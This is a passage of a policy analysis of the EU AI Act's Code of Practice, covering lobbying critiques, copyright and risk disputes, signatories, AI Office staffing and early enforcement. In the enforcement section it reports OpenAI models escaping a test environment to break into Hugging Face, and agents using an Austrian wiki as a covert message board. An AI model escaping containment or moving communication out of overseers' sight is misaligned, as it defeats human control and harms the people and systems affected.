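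The 2023 article suggested that a temporary code might be needed while methods for measuring a model's generality matured. It raised the idea under its first question, about the definition. The Code of Practice is also meant to be temporary, in a sense. The Act lets providers rely on codes initially, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes, and harmonised standards should later take over much of that role. But the Code left definitions to the Commission's guidelines, and the measurement gap it fills is in risk assessment, as the biology trial illustrates.

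The call for technical expertise in government has had more visible results. The European Commission says the AI Office employs technology specialists. Sioli's abstract for a keynote at a July 2025 machine learning workshop, *EU Policy for General Purpose AI under the AI Act*, also mentions a network of evaluators and a tender to build capacity for evaluation and enforcement.

The authors had asked for expertise "at all levels of government", and the scientific panel partly provides this. It supports national authorities as well as the Office, according to the European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025). It can also send the Office a "qualified alert" about a model that may pose a systemic risk. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that the Commission planned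 to rely on these alerts in the first year, before it gained its full investigative powers.

Küspert and her co-authors also raised the possibility of an "ecosystem of inspection", in which academics and civil society groups could assess models independently. The Code provides for outside evaluators before and after release, but the provider usually selects them and decides what access is adequate. The Code gives evaluators no right to test a model if the provider turns them away.

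## How outsiders have judged the Code and the AI Office

No published assessment of the Code or the AI Office appears to name Küspert. Critics and supporters have instead commented on the Commission, the Office and the thirteen experts who wrote the Code.

### Access to the drafters

On 30 April 2025, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, published an investigation based on interviews with insiders and confidential lobbying papers. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* concluded that large technology companies had "structural advantages" from early in the drafting.

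The investigation's main evidence was the separate workshops for model providers. Fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the reported list of invitees, while about 350 other organisations had no access. In the larger meetings, participants could not unmute themselves. They had to submit questions beforehand through an online tool and vote on them, and the Office normally took up the top ten. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, and Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a rights organisation, said the organisers told them only minor changes were still possible. The investigation's sources also said the other participants never received the minutes of the provider workshops, which conflicts with the official account.

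Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, denied any "structural favouring" and said everyone could contribute equally through the same channels, according to Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (2025). That claim is hard to reconcile with workshops that only providers could attend, even if the Code was mainly addressed to them. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the Act did not oblige the Office to include civil society at all. Google had complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers.

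The companies' access does not prove that they influenced the Code. The best evidence that they did is that Google and Microsoft both asked, in identical wording, for large-scale illegal discrimination to become an optional risk, and the third draft made it one. However, the experts gave a legal reason for the change and may have reached that view independently.

The two groups also objected to the consultants the Commission had hired to support the drafting. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024, and Intellera belongs to Accenture, which sells generative AI services. In June 2025 the groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, as Kroet reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (2025). Insiders told the investigators that the consultants mostly managed communications and prepared meetings, but also reviewed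 or summarised written comments for the drafters. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, said such ties do not automatically create a conflict of interest, though they could be a political problem. The outcome of the complaint is unclear.

In August 2026, the researchers Alvaro Oleart and Alejandro Flores Moleón made a broader criticism in the journal *Internet Policy Review*, arguing that large companies have become "co-stewards" of the rules that bind them. The companies help work out how to assess risks in practice, and they own much of the computing infrastructure that public authorities depend on. CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech* notes that this is an interpretation and that the AI Office still assesses compliance and enforces the law. But the criticism is fair on risk assessment, because the Code lets each signatory set its own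 limit for acceptable risk. A more balanced drafting process would not necessarily have changed that.

### Copyright

BusinessEurope, an employers' federation, called copyright the "make or break" chapter, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. The early drafts would have required signatories to check the copyright status of datasets they obtained from others. Google and Microsoft objected that such measures would reverse the burden of proof. The third draft only required signatories to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain adequate information.

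Writers were among the angriest participants. In *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025), the European Writers' Council called the process flawed and favourable to the AI industry. Nina George, the council's honorary president, wanted developers to name every copyrighted work they had used. She said that without such a list, authors can neither file complaints nor check whether developers respect their opt-outs.

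Rights-holders got part of what they wanted in the final copyright chapter. According to IAPP, signatories promise not to bypass paywalls, and their web crawlers must avoid sites known for piracy. Authors did not get a list of titles. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, complained that the provisions on copyright complaints and opt-outs had become worse.

### Which risks companies must assess

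The third draft also led Reporters Without Borders, one of the best-known participants, to leave the process. Its director general said the text had no "single concrete provision" against the dangers AI poses to reliable information, Eunews reported. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group that took part in three of the four working groups, stayed and sent comments warning that the draft was moving away from the spirit of the Act on transparency and fundamental rights. Some groups feared that their presence gave the process legitimacy, but also that the text would get weaker if they left.

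The most detailed objection came from eight people who had negotiated the Act for the Parliament and the Council. *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues, March 2025) argued that the drafters had confused two steps in the law. The first step selects models based on their capabilities or reach. The second requires the provider of a selected model to assess every systemic risk the model poses, including risks to fundamental rights and democracy. In the negotiators' view, the drafters had used the test for selecting models to shorten the list of risks.

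Their best evidence is a recital that lists harmful bias and discrimination among the systemic risks these models could pose. It makes the drafters' narrow reading less secure than it would be if based on the definition alone. But the letter quotes only the part of the definition that mentions fundamental rights and omits the requirement that a systemic risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. A recital cannot override an article. The final Code partly met the objection.

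Two of the Parliament's leading members on AI, Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara, welcomed the final text as a "first level of protection", according to Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*. Both also joined a protest by five members about late changes to it. IAPP reported that the group said the Commission had allowed elements on public transparency to be removed and the provisions on risk to be weakened. They also asked why nobody had consulted the Parliament when most providers had reportedly received the full text. If providers did receive it, this complaint about access is more serious than the one about workshops, because it concerns the stage when the last compromises were made.

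### Objections that the Code asks too much

The US government and much of industry thought the text too strict. In April 2025, the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission, calling the Code excessively burdensome and pushing for a pause in implementing the Act, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Corporate Europe Observatory. In early July, the heads of leading European companies asked for a two-year delay to the Act and the Code, according to Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025). CCIA Europe said even the final version went beyond the Act and put signatories at a disadvantage.

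The Commission refused any delay. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that AI stakeholders had helped design the Code and that it was "aligned with their needs".

In Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025), Martin Ebers argued that a code should clarify existing legal duties, but that the third draft added new ones. For instance, the draft required an external assessment of systemic risks before release, whereas the Act only requires the provider to evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing. The final version of the chapter kept external evaluation, with exceptions. Ebers was also right that few procedural rules governed the drafting, unlike the making of technical standards. He went too far in saying that the process lacked any input from the Parliament or oversight by member states, because the chairs had met a parliamentary working group and the AI Board.

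His main constitutional worry was that the Commission would approve the Code through an implementing act and so extend the law without the legislature. The Commission instead confirmed that the Code was adequate, which left it voluntary.

### The inquiry into energy information

One member of the European Parliament, whom the Ombudswoman did not name, raised the opposite legal problem. The Act requires providers to keep up-to-date information on the energy their models use, including during development, but the Code seems to exempt them in some circumstances. The member asked the Commission to bring the Code into line with the Act. The Commission replied that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate.

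Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*. She asked the Commission to address the energy rules and explain why it could not assess individual parts of the Code. She also asked how it would decide whether to give the Code general validity through an implementing act, and asked for a first meeting by 20 March, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. She does not appear to have published a result.

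The Commission's reply is not very satisfying, because leaving out something the Act requires surely bears on whether the code as a whole is adequate. The practical harm is probably small, though, since a voluntary code cannot cancel a legal duty and the Office can still ask for the missing figures. The question about the implementing act is now moot because the AI Omnibus removed that option.

### Effective altruism and the safety unit

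In March 2026, the regulatory news service MLex published *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?* In it, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote that many officials in the Office's AI safety unit have links to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Many of its members give priority to preventing catastrophes. Bertuzzi contrasted the movement with a tradition of AI ethics based on human rights, and suggested that the growing influence of the catastrophe-focused agenda could affect how the Office regulates companies. No reply from the Commission is publicly available.

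The Code's main list of risks fits this agenda, but independent experts wrote the list, and the Act also mentions weapons and loss of control. An official's links to a movement are also weak evidence of how they will decide a case. The unit's choice of investigations will be better evidence.

### Favourable judgements

Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, gave the Code a largely positive review in August 2025. It credited the drafters with clarifying the Act's duties and providing a model for making decisions about AI democratically. It acknowledged the complaints about access and speed, and recommended a public report on the difficulties of the process, including how to handle lobbying by very powerful companies.

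In *From Code to Compliance*, a similarly favourable policy brief from interface, Soder and Prović (2025) argued that the Code goes further than earlier voluntary promises because it specifies documents and deadlines and is tied to a law with fines. They expected the companies' reports to give regulators a first record of how AI developers manage risk in practice. They also thought independent chairs could be more accessible and legitimate than traditional standards bodies, where participation fees can exclude smaller organisations.

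This brief is not fully independent, because Interface is Küspert's former think tank and Ema Prović is a policy officer at the AI Office. The brief discloses Prović's job and says the views are the authors' own.

The two authors also identified weaknesses in the Code. The final text refers only to the EU's existing whistleblower law, which probably does not protect employees in the United States. Following the copyright chapter does not guarantee compliance with copyright law, which is for courts to decide. They also wrote that the drafters wanted the safety chapter to cover 5 to 15 providers, while the compute threshold already captured about 33 models. The mismatch is smaller than it looks because one provider can have several models.

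### Who signed

By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed the Code, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. Google signed despite warning that the Code could slow AI development in Europe.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code's "over-reach" would throttle advanced AI in Europe. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter in 2025, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright, while Meta has to do this for all its duties.

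Chatham House took the signatures as a sign that technology companies complain about EU rules but mostly try to comply. That seems right, although signing also brought advantages, including lenient treatment in the first year. The companies had bargaining power while the text was still being negotiated, because the drafters needed them to sign. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be "a joke" if providers did not sign.

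### Staff and expertise

Transformer, a publication about AI, reported that the Office was struggling to recruit in the autumn of 2025. The Office had more than 125 staff and planned to hire another 35 by the end of the year, but it still lacked a head for its safety unit and a lead scientific adviser. Recent vacancies offered lightly taxed salaries of between $55,000 and $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn millions. Applicants had to be EU citizens. They often waited months, and some took other jobs in the meantime.

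The UK's AI Security Institute had about 250 staff at the time, roughly 90 of them technical, and could hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. The comparison is a little unfair to the AI Office, which, unlike the British institute, has to enforce a law. It therefore needs lawyers and investigators as well as people who can test models.

By mid-2026 the Office had grown to more than 140 people, still short of the roughly 160 it had planned for the end of 2025. More than 40 worked in the safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, according to figures from Virkkunen reported by Agence Europe. In late July, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave a figure of 36 for the unit that evaluates models. Virkkunen and Stan may have counted differently. Both figures are far below the 200 that Axel Voss, one of the Act's negotiators,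 had wanted for the safety and compliance units. The Office has since filled the post of lead scientific adviser.

### Enforcement since August 2026

In July 2026, shortly before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, OpenAI confirmed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that Benifei complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post and urged the Office to be more active. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* indicates that OpenAI did notify the EU under the Act, but it is unclear whether it did so before publishing the post.

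The Office opened a complaints tool for the public, a channel for companies that build on others' models, and a tool for whistleblowers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Mätzler described the supervision before August as very cooperative.

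The Commission required more than 30 companies to explain how they comply with the copyright rules. It chose those that had not published a summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. It also asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent model theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. Virkkunen told Euractiv that not every provider received a request, because the Commission was already in close contact with some.

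These requests provide early, limited evidence about the concern over the safety unit's priorities. The safety questions are consistent with a focus on catastrophe, but they would also help with other harms, and the copyright requests were unrelated to catastrophe. Neither set's public description mentions discrimination or other fundamental rights issues.

A second OpenAI case tested the reporting duty in September. The company confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission said it had received an incident report, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). OpenAI's management had reportedly known for weeks. Regnier would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed it "without undue delay", as the Act requires.

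On 11 September Regnier said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control and added that the Commission could restrict or even recall a model in extreme cases. By then ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

A recall would normally come late in the procedure, after a structured dialogue in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. The Commission can also fine a company for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model, and a fine can reach €15 million even where that exceeds 3% of turnover, according to Cornelißen. By early December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have announced any fine, restriction or recall under the rules on general-purpose models.
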